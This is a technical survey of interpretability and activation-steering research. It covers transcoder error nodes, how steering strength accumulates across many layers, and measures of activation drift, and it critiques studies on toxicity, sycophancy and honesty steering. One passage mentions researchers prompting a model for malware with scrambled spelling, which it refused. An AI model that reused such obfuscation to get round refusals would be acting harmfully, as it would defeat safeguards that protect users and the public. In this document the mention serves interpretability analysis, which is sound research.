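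The first transcoder and its error node together give exactly the original MLP output, so the next transcoder receives its original input. The same is true at every later layer, so all the activations and logits match those of the original model. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are computed from that input. Researchers usually also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their original values. This isn't needed for the match, but it makes the direct effects between features linear, so the contributions to a feature's score add up.

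An exact match is not evidence that the transcoders approximate the MLPs well. A transcoder that always output zero would also produce an exact match, because its error node would supply the entire MLP output. *Circuit Tracing* uses a more informative measure, the replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders.

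The graph doesn't explain the rest of the influence, because error nodes affect other nodes but have no incoming connections. In one case, Anthropic's researchers used scrambled spelling to ask the model for malware, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features related to refusal. Freezing attention leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens.

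The drift returns when the error nodes are removed. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Marks and colleagues found that removing these nodes severely disrupted the model when the sparse autoencoders were on the residual stream, but did less damage when they were on attention or MLP outputs. The skip connection probably explains the difference. An autoencoder on the stream replaces everything the model has computed so far, so later layers lose whatever it misses. An approximation of one MLP's output affects only what that MLP adds, because the skip connection carries the rest of the stream past it unchanged.

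### Frozen errors and interventions

Researchers use attribution graphs to predict the effect of changing a feature, but the change moves the model away from the run in which they recorded the errors. If an intervention shifts an MLP's input from u to u + v, the original MLP outputs T(u + v) + e(u + v), while the local replacement model outputs T(u + v) + e(u). The prediction is wrong by e(u + v) − e(u), the change in reconstruction error.

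*Circuit Tracing* compares the local replacement model's response to a perturbation with the original model's. One layer after the perturbation, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, and the responses diverged more in length than in direction. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, because when a perturbation lengthens the residual stream, a frozen divisor cannot grow to dampen the response.

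The selection rule can also make the reconstruction error change abruptly. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has two perpendicular features and keeps only the larger one. For the state (1.00, 0.98), it keeps the first feature and reconstructs (1.00, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0.98). A small intervention changes the state to (0.97, 0.98). The second feature is now larger, so the reconstruction becomes (0, 0.98) and the true error becomes (0.97, 0). Adding the old error to the new reconstruction predicts (0, 1.96), which counts the second feature twice and leaves out the first. The state moved by only 0.03, but this prediction is off by about 1.4. If we had kept the original selection and lowered the first feature to 0.97, adding the old error would have given the correct state.

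Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found the same problem in Pythia-70M, using autoencoders that keep 16 of 32,768 features at layers 3 and 4. Setting one active feature to zero at layer 3 changed which features were kept at layer 4 in 84% of cases. An ordinary attribution graph holds that selection fixed, so Li tried a version that adds the predicted changes to all the feature scores and then selects again. This reduced the median error in the predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

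The improved version was nevertheless worse at predicting the model's output. Li tested both versions on subject–verb agreement, inserting the predicted features at layer 4 and holding the reconstruction error fixed. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error in the predicted change of the logit difference was 0.285 for the improved version, 0.146 for the old one, and 0.237 for a prediction of no change. As in the example with two features, the entering and leaving features produced a larger change than the real one. The change in the reconstruction error would have cancelled the excess, but Li's test left that change out.

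The output test covers one task in a very small model. The problem also depends on the rule for selecting features. With an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, features rise gradually from zero, and those that crossed zero accounted for very little of the change. In the cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing*, features jump from zero to a threshold, so a similar problem could occur, though its size would depend on the thresholds.

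Predictions that pass through several layers of features are less reliable still. When Li predicted the features at a middle layer, converted them back into a stream vector and used that to predict the next layer, the error was 0.884 with the old selection and 0.999 with the new one, hardly better than predicting no change. A linear prediction that stayed in the residual stream through both blocks had an error of only 0.053. There is also little reason to approximate for a modest number of interventions, since rerunning the original block can be faster. For 48 interventions on an A100 GPU, rerunning the block took 2.93 milliseconds, while the graph with the new selection took 10.3.

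## Steering many layers at once

The usual method for computing a steering vector produces one for every layer with little extra work. Under simple assumptions, adding them all makes the total steering strength grow with the number of layers, which pushes the model far beyond the behaviour the vectors represent.

### How separate vectors add up

Let g(l) be the mean-difference steering vector for the state entering layer l, which measures the natural gap between two behaviours there. Suppose the layers carry this gap forward linearly, so that g(l+1) = J(l) g(l), where J(l) is the Jacobian of the whole layer. If a researcher adds g(l) at a single layer l, the later layers turn it into the natural gap at each later depth, so the final drift is g(L), the full difference between the two behaviours.

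Now suppose the researcher adds the natural gap at K layers. Each edit alone would cause a final drift of g(L), and in a linear model the drifts add up:

D(L) = g(L) + g(L) + ... + g(L) = K g(L)

Steering all 32 layers of a model would push its final state 32 times as far as the natural difference. Dividing each vector by the number of steered layers removes the overshoot.

The sum grows more slowly if the propagated contributions point in different directions. If they are orthogonal and all have length c, their sum has length c√K, or about 5.7c for 32 layers. Dividing by √K then keeps the total at c, while dividing by K would leave less than a fifth of that. In general, if ρ is the average cosine similarity between the contributions,

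‖D(L)‖ = c √(K + K(K − 1)ρ)

Even moderate similarity brings the total close to the K-fold case. For K = 32 and ρ = 0.5, the length is about 23c, and dividing by √K still leaves about 4c. The final-layer shifts from Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors were more similar than that, and other real contributions may be too.

The linear assumption probably exaggerates the overshoot, because it attributes the whole gap at one layer to the gap at the layer before. On real prompts, attention heads can keep adding to the gap by reading earlier tokens that differ between the two sets of prompts, so an early edit reproduces only part of the final gap. The edits would not accumulate at all if each layer discarded the gap and rebuilt it from earlier tokens, but skip connections make this unlikely.

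A second problem, which rescaling does not fix, is that every vector comes from unsteered runs. An edit at layer 10 changes the activations at layer 11, but the layer 11 vector still describes the gap between the unsteered activations and the target. In the linear example, the first edit closes this gap, so the correct second edit is zero. In a nonlinear model, the remaining gap can differ in direction as well as size. Some methods therefore re-estimate each vector with the earlier edits in place.

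### From one layer to thirty-two

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) varied the number of steered layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the multilingual Aya-Expanse-8B, which both have 32 layers. They used yes/no questions about six traits, including conscientiousness, belief in Christianity and a desire to create allies. Some questions present a statement that contradicts the trait, such as "I am flighty and irresponsible", so the trait-matching answer is "No".

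The researchers computed a mean-difference vector for each layer and added it at the last token throughout generation. They steered one to five layers, or all 32, with a strength of either 1 or 1/√K at each layer. They mainly measured how much the probability of the trait-matching answer changed, counting only "Yes" and "No". To check fluency, they had the steered model explain its answer in 200 tokens and computed the explanation's perplexity with GPT-2 medium.

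Steering all 32 layers of Llama at full strength lowered the probability of the trait-matching answer by 12 to 32 percentage points across all six traits. For five of them, the probability ended within a point of 50%, about what a model would score by giving the same answer to every question. Perplexity rose by 4,607 for one trait, and the results list three others only as collapsed. Perplexity fell by 9 and 17 for the remaining two, even though one of them had lost 32 points of probability. Repetitive text could explain such a fall in perplexity.

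At the lower strength, steering the same 32 layers improved all six traits. The table compares several ways of choosing layers, with Llama's results averaged over the traits. The researchers used the correct answers to the test questions to find the "best fixed" sets, which contain the layers that help most on average when steered alone. LayerNavigator (Sun et al., 2025) doesn't need these answers because it scores layers using the activations already recorded to compute the vectors. Both of these methods steer the same layers on every question, while the method in the last row chooses layers for each question.

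| Layers steered | Strength per layer | Change in probability (points) | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 1 | −26.2 | text collapses |
| All 32 | 1/√32 | +9.2 | +5.2 |
| Best fixed 2 | 1 | +8.9 | +3.0 |
| Best fixed 3 | 1 | +4.4 | +30 |
| Best fixed 5 | 1 | −11.0 | +151 |
| LayerNavigator's top 3 | 1 | +8.9 | +2.3 |
| Chosen per question, 2.6 on average | 1 | +16.0 | +5.6 |

Reducing the strength from 1 to about 0.18 improved the worst result in the table enough to match the best fixed sets, without selecting layers. Most of the damage at full strength therefore came from steering too strongly rather than from steering unsuitable layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono did not test a strength of 1/K, so an even lower strength might have worked better.

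Steering all 32 layers of Aya had little effect. The probability of the trait-matching answer moved by at most 1.2 points for any trait, and perplexity moved by less than 1. One reason is that Aya already gave the trait-matching answer a probability of at least 99% on 80% of the questions, while Llama did so on 42%. Aya's vectors also shift the answer logits about a tenth as much per layer as Llama's, though the researchers call this estimate provisional.

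But neither reason can fully explain the result. Steering the best fixed set of three layers raised Aya's probability by 12.6 points for conscientiousness, and steering the best fixed set of five lowered it by 32.7 points for the desire to create allies. When all 32 layers are steered together, the other layers presumably cancel most of these effects.

### Where the text breaks down

Nelwan and Wicaksono counted a severe failure whenever steering raised an explanation's perplexity by more than 100. Of 942 severe failures, 915 came from a single combination, Llama steered at full strength towards a desire to create allies. The number rose from 30 with three layers to 261 with four and 624 with five. The combination has only 100 test questions, so these counts must include several sets of layers for each question and are not failure rates.

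The best fixed set gives a clearer picture of how the damage grows, because each larger set adds one layer to the one before. These are the results for the same trait in Llama:

| Layers steered | Change in probability (points), strength 1 | Change in perplexity, strength 1 | Change in perplexity, strength 1/√K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +8.0 | +5 | +3 |
| 3 | −0.6 | +160 | +7 |
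| 4 | −20.3 | +810 | +7 |
| 5 | −30.3 | +810 | +9 |

Steering three layers changed the average probability of the trait-matching answer by only −0.6 points, but the effect differed between two groups of questions. On the 44 questions where unsteered Llama gave that answer a probability below 99%, steering raised it by an average of 39.1 points. On the other 56, where the probability was already at least 99%, the same steering must therefore have lowered it by about 32 points on average.

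### How many layers a question needs

The most effective layers lie in the middle of the network, and their vectors are similar. Among the vectors for layers 13 to 19, the average cosine similarity is 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya, and it reaches 0.92 for some neighbouring layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono conclude that neighbouring layers are close substitutes with subadditive effects. In Llama, pairs of layers with more similar vectors tended to have lower interaction effects, with a rank correlation of about −0.5.

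However, the interactions changed the probability by only a few thousandths, while the effects of single layers were about a hundred times as large. For most pairs of layers, the combined effect was close to the sum of the separate effects.

On questions about phenomenal consciousness, Llama started at 81.7%, and steering the best one, two and three layers for each question raised this to 91.1%, 96.0% and 97.6%. The gains shrink with each added layer, but this may only reflect measuring them in probabilities instead of logits.

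The best number of layers varies between questions. Nelwan and Wicaksono tried all 4,960 possible sets of three layers on each question where the model was less than 99% sure of the trait-matching answer. For 33% of these questions in Llama and 61% in Aya, the best set included one of the first three layers, where steering has almost no effect, so two layers were effectively enough. When all three layers in the best set had an effect, the third added an average of 8.0 points in Llama and 7.3 in Aya.

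Choosing the three layers with the largest individual effects on a question achieved 93% to 100% of the exhaustive search's gain in Llama and 68% to 98% in Aya. Both procedures require the correct answer, so for practical use the researchers trained a small network to predict the ranking of layers from the prompt and a classifier to predict which answer steering should favour.

An adaptive gate then controls the dose by choosing how many layers to steer. It adds layers one at a time in the predicted order, with a short test run after each. It stops when another layer raises the favoured answer's probability by less than 0.1 points, or when the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" becomes too low or drops too sharply. The limit is five layers, or three if the unsteered model gives the other answer a higher probability. On average, the gate used 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya.

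The gate gave a slightly larger average gain than always steering the top three predicted layers (8.9 points instead of 8.6) and a smaller rise in perplexity (2.8 instead of 3.2). It also reduced severe failures from five to three. For Llama's desire to create allies, the gate cut the rise in perplexity from 45 to 20, but also cut the gain from 15.9 points to 10.6. When the researchers applied other stopping rules to the recorded results, only one that checked the perplexity of the generated text eliminated the severe failures. The answer probabilities alone are not enough to predict that the explanation is about to break down.

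The benchmark is also unusually easy for this method. The classifier picks the trait-matching answer for 96.6% of the test questions, so simply outputting its prediction would work about as well as steering. Open-ended writing, which has no single correct answer to predict, would be a better test.

### Direction or size

Nelwan and Wicaksono argue that the direction of the push matters more than its size. As the best fixed set of layers grew from one to five, the wrong answers it corrected rose from 140 to 228 out of 2,400 test cases, but the right answers it spoiled rose from 12 to 249. Choosing layers for each question, based on each layer's effect on its own, spoiled none. In Llama, wherever the fixed set harmed questions whose trait-matching answer was "No", it helped those whose trait-matching answer was "Yes" by 10 to 19 points. Too strong a push would not explain this difference by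 itself. The vectors apparently push the model somewhat towards the word "Yes" as well as towards the trait.

The per-question method uses the correct answer to find layers that favour it, so the absence of spoiled answers is weaker evidence than it seems. Choosing better layers also had limited effect when the model strongly favoured the wrong answer. Of 206 such questions, 155 stayed wrong under every method, including the exhaustive search.

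The evidence suggests that the size of the shift determines whether the text stays readable, though its direction seems to affect which answers suffer. Nelwan and Wicaksono observed that the final state's length stays about the same when the text collapses, and inferred that the steering direction crowds out other information after normalisation. But that would still require a large shift, which can turn the state without lengthening it. In the worst case, perplexity rose by 9 instead of 810 when the strength was reduced to 1/√K. In their appendix, they themselves attribute the collapse to accumulated magnitude.

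### Equal coefficients and unequal doses

*CircuitSteer* attributes the failure of multi-layer steering instead to vectors that point in incompatible directions at different layers. Its method starts from sparse-autoencoder features at four layers of Gemma-2-2B or five layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It links two features in successive chosen layers if they are active on the same prompts and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. It keeps the links that occur more often on prompts with the target behaviour than on contrasting prompts. Each layer's steering vector is the average direction of its linked features, and one coefficient sets the strength at every layer.

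The experimenters compared this with adding ordinary mean-difference vectors at the same layers, using prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The table shows the results for Gemma at a fixed coefficient. A perplexity ratio of 1 means steering left perplexity unchanged.

| Layers steered | CircuitSteer: fall in toxicity | CircuitSteer: perplexity ratio | Mean-difference: fall in toxicity | Mean-difference: perplexity ratio |
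|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.101 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.84 | 0.101 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.97 | 0.101 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.92 | 0.101 | 6.37 |

The paper concludes that adding layers helps only when the vectors are aligned. But the mean-difference vector removed more toxicity at one layer than CircuitSteer did at four. Adding layers then left its effect unchanged to three decimal places, probably because almost no toxicity remained. If so, further layers could only increase the dose. The comparison also uses the same coefficient for both methods without matching the vectors' lengths, so the doses may have been very different from the start.

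A second experiment varied the coefficient and accepted only results with a perplexity ratio of at most 1.5. Plain addition at the same four layers reduced toxicity by up to 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's best result of 0.113. It stayed within the perplexity limit at only two of the seven coefficients, while CircuitSteer did so at all seven. CircuitSteer is therefore easier to tune, but the same pattern would appear if the mean-difference vectors were longer, even if alignment made no difference.

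CircuitSteer has a clearer advantage in reducing sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an opinion the user has expressed. In Gemma, it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer by 0.057, while plain addition exceeded the perplexity limit at every nonzero coefficient tested. The sweep covered only seven values from −4 to 2, so plain addition might have worked with a coefficient closer to zero.

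Tests of the method's components also give mixed support for alignment. Without the alignment requirement, CircuitSteer failed the perplexity limit on sycophancy in Gemma but did slightly better on toxicity (0.088 instead of 0.075). On sycophancy in Llama, steering a single layer reduced the behavior more than the full method did (0.193 compared with 0.128) and affected perplexity less. Llama's toxicity results are hard to interpret. The reduction grew from 0.082 to 0.099 as the number of layers rose from one to four, but perplexity was only 6% to 10% of its unsteered value, and the paper associates values near zero with repetitive or collapsed text.

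### Vectors trained together

Training the vectors jointly can avoid both the overshoot and the mismatch with unsteered activations. *PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to steer Qwen3.5-9B towards seven tutoring moves, such as giving a hint or asking a student to justify a step. Each move had 12 trained vectors, one for every second layer from 6 to 28. The training made responses that used the move more likely and responses that used other moves less likely. All 12 edits were active throughout training, so each vector could adjust to the effects of the others.

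The training also penalised the squared length of the vectors, which favours spreading the edit across layers. In the linear example, suppose K aligned vectors must add up to a fixed total g after propagation, and each layer's edit carries forward equally well. The sum of their squared lengths is smallest when each contributes g/K, so joint training can produce the 1/K scaling even if it isn't imposed.

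Fawzi and colleagues compared the 12 edits with a single edit at layer 20, scaled to the combined length of the 12, to separate the effect of the number of layers from that of the total size of the edits. The 12-layer version produced each of the seven intended moves significantly more often. This is stronger evidence for multi-layer steering than a comparison at equal coefficients.

The team tested a single-layer edit only at layer 20, so the result does not show that every single-layer edit would do worse. In another experiment, removing the edits at layers 6 to 12 reduced the success rate for six of the seven moves, while removing those at layers 22 to 28 reduced it for none and improved it for one. Vectors trained only for the early layers were also competitive on several moves, while those trained only for the late layers did much worse on most. A single edit at layer 8 or 10 might therefore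 have done better than the one at layer 20. Matching the edits' lengths also does not make their effects equal, because later layers amplify some directions far more than others.

Jointly trained vectors still need to be applied at a suitable strength. The success rate was usually highest at strengths between 1 and 2, and relevance and fluency fell sharply above 2. For the move of giving feedback, the success rate rose from 48% at a strength of 1 to 72% at 1.5.

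Another way to coordinate the vectors is to derive them from fine-tuning. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, trained a small set of weight changes, called an adapter, for each behaviour. Let h_l(x, s) be the output of layer l for an input x when the adapter has strength s. The steering vector is the derivative of this output at s = 0, averaged over M recorded inputs:

v(l) = (1/M) Σ ∂h_l(x_m, s)/∂s at s = 0

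The derivative holds the layer's input fixed, so the vector contains only that layer's own response to the adapter, not shifts inherited from earlier layers. In principle, a researcher can add these vectors at every layer without counting any shift more than once. The approximation gets worse as s grows, by an amount that depends on the layer's second derivatives.

Kunda and colleagues steered three models towards elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language, separately and in combination. They used a classifier to check whether each output showed the requested behaviours. They tested an adapter that simply adds the three behaviours' weight changes and another that includes trained corrections for combinations.

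| Model | One layer, with corrections | All layers, with corrections | One layer, simple sum | All layers, simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 31.8% | 33.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 42.5% | 35.4% | 40.7% | 32.6% |

Steering all layers helped Qwen considerably and Gemma slightly, but made Mistral worse. With the corrections, Mistral's success rate for analogies fell from 16.6% to 0.3%, which accounts for most of its loss. The two conditions used separately trained adapters, so they differed in more than the number of layers. The classifier scored only the requested style, so a higher score does not show that the text stayed fluent.

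The dose was distributed differently in each model. To measure this, Kunda and colleagues computed an effective layer count,

P = 1/Σ p(l)²

where p(l) is layer l's share of the vectors' total squared length. If K layers have equal shares and the rest have none, P equals K. The average was 7.4 for Qwen, 11.1 for Mistral and 20.3 for Gemma. Qwen gained the most with the most concentrated steering, but Gemma gained slightly with the widest spread, while Mistral lost with an intermediate one. Concentration alone does not predict whether steering every layer will help.

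### Spreading a fixed total over depth

If the total dose is fixed, the remaining choice is how much of it each layer should receive. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, proposed a bell-shaped schedule:

α(l) = exp(−(l − μ)²/(2σ²))

The steering strength follows a bell curve across layers, with a peak of 1 at layer μ, near the middle of the network, and a width set by σ. If the curve fits within the network, the strengths add up to about 2.5σ. With σ = 4, the total is therefore about the same as steering ten layers at a strength of 1 each.

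Góral and colleagues tested the bell-shaped schedule on MASK, a benchmark that asks a model a factual question neutrally, then pressures it to answer falsely. The honesty score measures whether the two answers agree. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, they kept the total steering norm fixed and compared the bell-shaped schedule with three others. The uniform schedule divided the total equally among all layers, the box schedule divided it among neighbouring layers around the best single layer, and the random schedule assigned it arbitrarily. The bell-shaped schedule improved honesty the most in both models.

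The result suggests that the distribution of steering strength across layers matters, but it does not establish that a smooth curve helps. The team tuned the curve's centre and width on a quarter of the benchmark, while a uniform schedule has no such parameters to tune. A total strength that suits one schedule may also be too large or too small for another. Testing each schedule at its own best total would separate these possibilities.

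Góral and colleagues also compared the curve with single-layer steering in seven models. The curve did better in six of them according to the abstract, but five according to the conclusion. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the honesty score was 27.0% without steering, 24.4% with single-layer steering, and 33.9% with the curve. The team had tuned the single-layer edit too, so the drop suggests that the settings they chose on the validation questions did not work well on the rest. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, single-layer steering did better, raising the score from 18.9% to 40.7%, while the curve raised it to 32.9%.

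### Why the results disagree

Many of these experiments change the total strength of the edits whenever they change the number of layers. This is why adding layers looks harmful when each layer receives a full-strength, separately computed vector, but can help when the vectors are weaker. The two studies that kept the total length of the edits equal both found that spreading it over several layers worked better than the alternatives they tested. Training the vectors jointly reduces the problem by letting each one produce part of the intended effect, while lowering their strength limits the damage from vectors that duplicate one another's effect.

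The choice of layers matters even when the researcher can tune the strength of the edits. In *CircuitSteer*'s experiments on Gemma, mean-difference vectors at the last three layers reduced toxicity by 0.070 at the best acceptable coefficient, while the same kind of vector at four layers spread through the network reduced it by 0.232. The weak contribution of late layers in *PIVOT* fits this result. A late edit has fewer layers after it to turn it into a change in behaviour, and adding more late edits does not increase the number of layers that follow.

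Results also differ between models, and neither dose nor layer choice has yet explained why. Steering the same sets of layers ruined Llama's text but left Aya's almost unchanged. Mistral-7B did better with steering at a single layer in both *First-Order Steering* and the honesty experiments, although the studies used different versions of the model and entirely different vectors. Two results are too few to show that Mistral responds badly in general to edits spread across many layers.

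To test whether extra layers help a particular model, a researcher would need to tune the strength separately for each number of layers, then compare text quality at the same change in behaviour. Góral and colleagues tuned both the single-layer edit and the bell-shaped schedule, but they measured only honesty, so their results do not show how much either one reduced fluency.

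## Measuring how far the state has moved and whether it matters

Behaviour scores and perplexity can show that a multi-layer edit has gone wrong, but not at which layer. Logging the drift D(l) at every layer can help locate the problem. This requires reducing each drift vector, which has thousands of entries, to a few numbers, and the usual ways of doing so often give conflicting results.

### Length, angle and direction

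The simplest measure is the length of the drift divided by the length of the unedited state, ‖D(l)‖/‖u(l)‖. The division matters because the unedited state usually grows with depth. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) overwrote one token's state at layer 26 of Qwen-2.5-3B with a random vector. By layer 35 the drift had grown from 122 to 467, but the unedited state had grown almost as fast, so the relative drift rose only from 1.41 to 1.51.

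A few very large coordinates can distort this measure. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that some activations are 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, these large activations occur in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They inflate ‖u(l)‖, so a shift that changes all the other coordinates substantially can look tiny.

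*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how much a dominant direction can hide when the drift is a reconstruction error. In the middle layers of the models studied, the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, a share written as w₁. If an autoencoder reproduces that component almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w₁) times the unexplained share of the total. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component. Leaving out the first token reduces w₁ from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen it stays at 99.7%. It is therefore safer to log the drift both with and without the dominant component.

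The angle between the two states comes from

cos θ = u·x/(‖u‖ ‖x‖)

Cosine similarity ignores changes that only lengthen the state, and normalisation removes those from the next block's input anyway. Large coordinates also make all states look alike, so a cosine similarity means little without a natural baseline. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports similarities above 0.99 after steering, patching and noising in Gemma 3, and treats them as well within natural variation. But the middle 90% of natural pairs lay between 0.997 and 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. In the same experiments, edits at two neighbouring token positions caused similar drift but had very different effects on the model's expressed confidence.

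In steering, some of the drift is intended. If v̂ is the steering direction, scaled to length 1, the drift splits into

D = (v̂·D) v̂ + D⊥

where D⊥ is everything off target. *The Halt Vector* (2026) applies this split to adapters trained to reproduce a steering edit. Adapters with more off-target drift had lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.80. The split is less reliable further from the edit, because later layers turn the shift and a perfectly useful effect can then count as off target. Projecting onto each layer's own mean-difference vector reduces this problem.

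### Distance from natural states

The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much natural states vary in each direction:

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural states at that layer. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) computes this distance on a reduced set of principal components and calls a state off-distribution if its distance exceeds the 95th percentile for natural states. Using fewer components makes Σ easier to estimate but leaves out movement outside them. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags any distance above 2 by default. That threshold is far too low for a full residual stream. If natural states follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, their typical distance from the mean is about √d, or 64 for a stream with 4,096 dimensions.

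A small example shows how these measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a state has three coordinates that vary independently, with means of 100, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 20, 0.5 and 0.1. The model chooses between two tokens, and the logit difference, ignoring normalisation, is twice the second coordinate. From the mean state, shift A adds 10 to the first coordinate, shift B subtracts 2 from the second, and shift C adds 1 to the third.

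| Measure | Shift A | Shift B | Shift C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative length | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Angle | 0.05° | 1.15° | 0.57° |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| KL divergence of the output (nats) | 0 | 1.52 | 0 |

A is the longest shift and C is the least natural, but only B changes the output. B ranks first by angle, but C would rank first if it were three times as long, even though it would still not change the output. None of the first three measures depends on which directions the later layers use.

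*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) weights directions the opposite way. It measures movement as (x − u)ᵀ S (x − u), where S is the average of hhᵀ over natural states h, so movement along a direction with large natural activations counts for more. They reason that such directions carry features the model uses often. Applied to the raw shifts above, the measure would give A a much higher value, though their method avoids such cases by keeping the state's length fixed. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy across six benchmarks. But if the steered models differed mainly in steering strength, almost any measure of drift would correlate with the loss of accuracy. A comparison with the shift's unweighted length would show whether the weighting helps.

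### Changes in the output

KL divergence measures the effect on the output directly. For a small shift v,

KL ≈ ½ vᵀ G v, with G = Jᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) J

where p holds the unedited token probabilities and J is the Jacobian from the edited state to the logits. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that this formula closely predicted the measured KL for random directions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also counted how many directions carry most of the sensitivity in G. The median was 23 to 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the stream's dimensions. A long drift can therefore have almost no effect on the next token. Mean-difference vectors had 90% more influence on the logits than random vectors of the same length, and linear probes had 38% more.

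The formula breaks down for large edits, including those that exceed the plateau-breaking angle. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives KL values for random noise at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Increasing the noise fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, multiplied the median KL by 25, as the formula predicts. Increasing it from 2 to 5 should have multiplied the KL by 6.25, but multiplied it by only 1.9. Once the output is badly disrupted, KL is a poor guide to how much further the state has moved.

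KL at the next token also misses delayed effects. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, disturbing the directions of greatest variance changed the output immediately, while disturbing the next group of directions changed it only several tokens later. Computing KL at every position of a fixed continuation would detect these effects if the continuation is long enough.

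Other output measures can rank edits differently. In *StateSwap* (2026), which tested interventions on multiple-choice questions, editing layers 13–15 and editing layers 11–20 changed the logit vector by the same average cosine distance, 0.108, but the average KL was 1.00 for the first window and 1.49 for the second. KL depends mainly on likely tokens, while cosine distance gives them no extra weight. Neither measure separates the intended change from side effects.

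Perplexity (PPL), which researchers usually compute with an unsteered model, can stay low when the generated text becomes repetitive. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B towards formal language, and perplexity was only 1.15 times the unsteered value even though one completion in ten was stuck in a loop. Milder steering made the text more generic, which lowered perplexity to between 0.72 and 0.90 times the unsteered value. Pletenev therefore used |log(PPL steered/PPL unsteered)|, which increases whether perplexity rises or falls from the unsteered value, and rejected any setting where more than 5% of completions were empty or had fewer than half unique four-word sequences.

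Even these checks can miss incoherent text. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards and away from six personas and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the responses for coherence. Coherence collapsed sooner when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it, but perplexity rose by similar amounts in both directions. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by at most 0.5% for five of the personas, even at strengths where the text was incoherent.

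### Whether an unnatural state invalidates a conclusion

When a patch produces the expected answer, researchers usually conclude that the model uses the patched information in the same way on ordinary inputs. This inference is weaker if the patched state could never occur naturally.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that three common methods produced such states in Llama models. The methods were patching with a mean-difference vector, reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns to rotate the activations so that a few coordinates carry one variable, then swaps those coordinates between runs. They compared edited states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of states has to move to match the other.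 For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states.

Some divergence is unavoidable when a patch replaces only part of a state. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each can give (r, r), which is √2 times as far from the centre. Grant and colleagues proved that among convex regions, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem. Patching a token's whole state avoids the problem at that token, but the new state may still not fit the surrounding tokens.

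They call a divergence v harmless if it lies in the behavioural null space, meaning that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural state x in question, where ψ is the rest of the computation. A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit or circuit that natural inputs leave inactive in that context. Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. A shift that leaves the final answer unchanged can still alter an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim about that layer.

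Their example of a hidden pathway is a state of four numbers that feeds three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and the network answers A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit 3 outputs zero for all four states. The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This changes the answer to A only because it activates unit 3.

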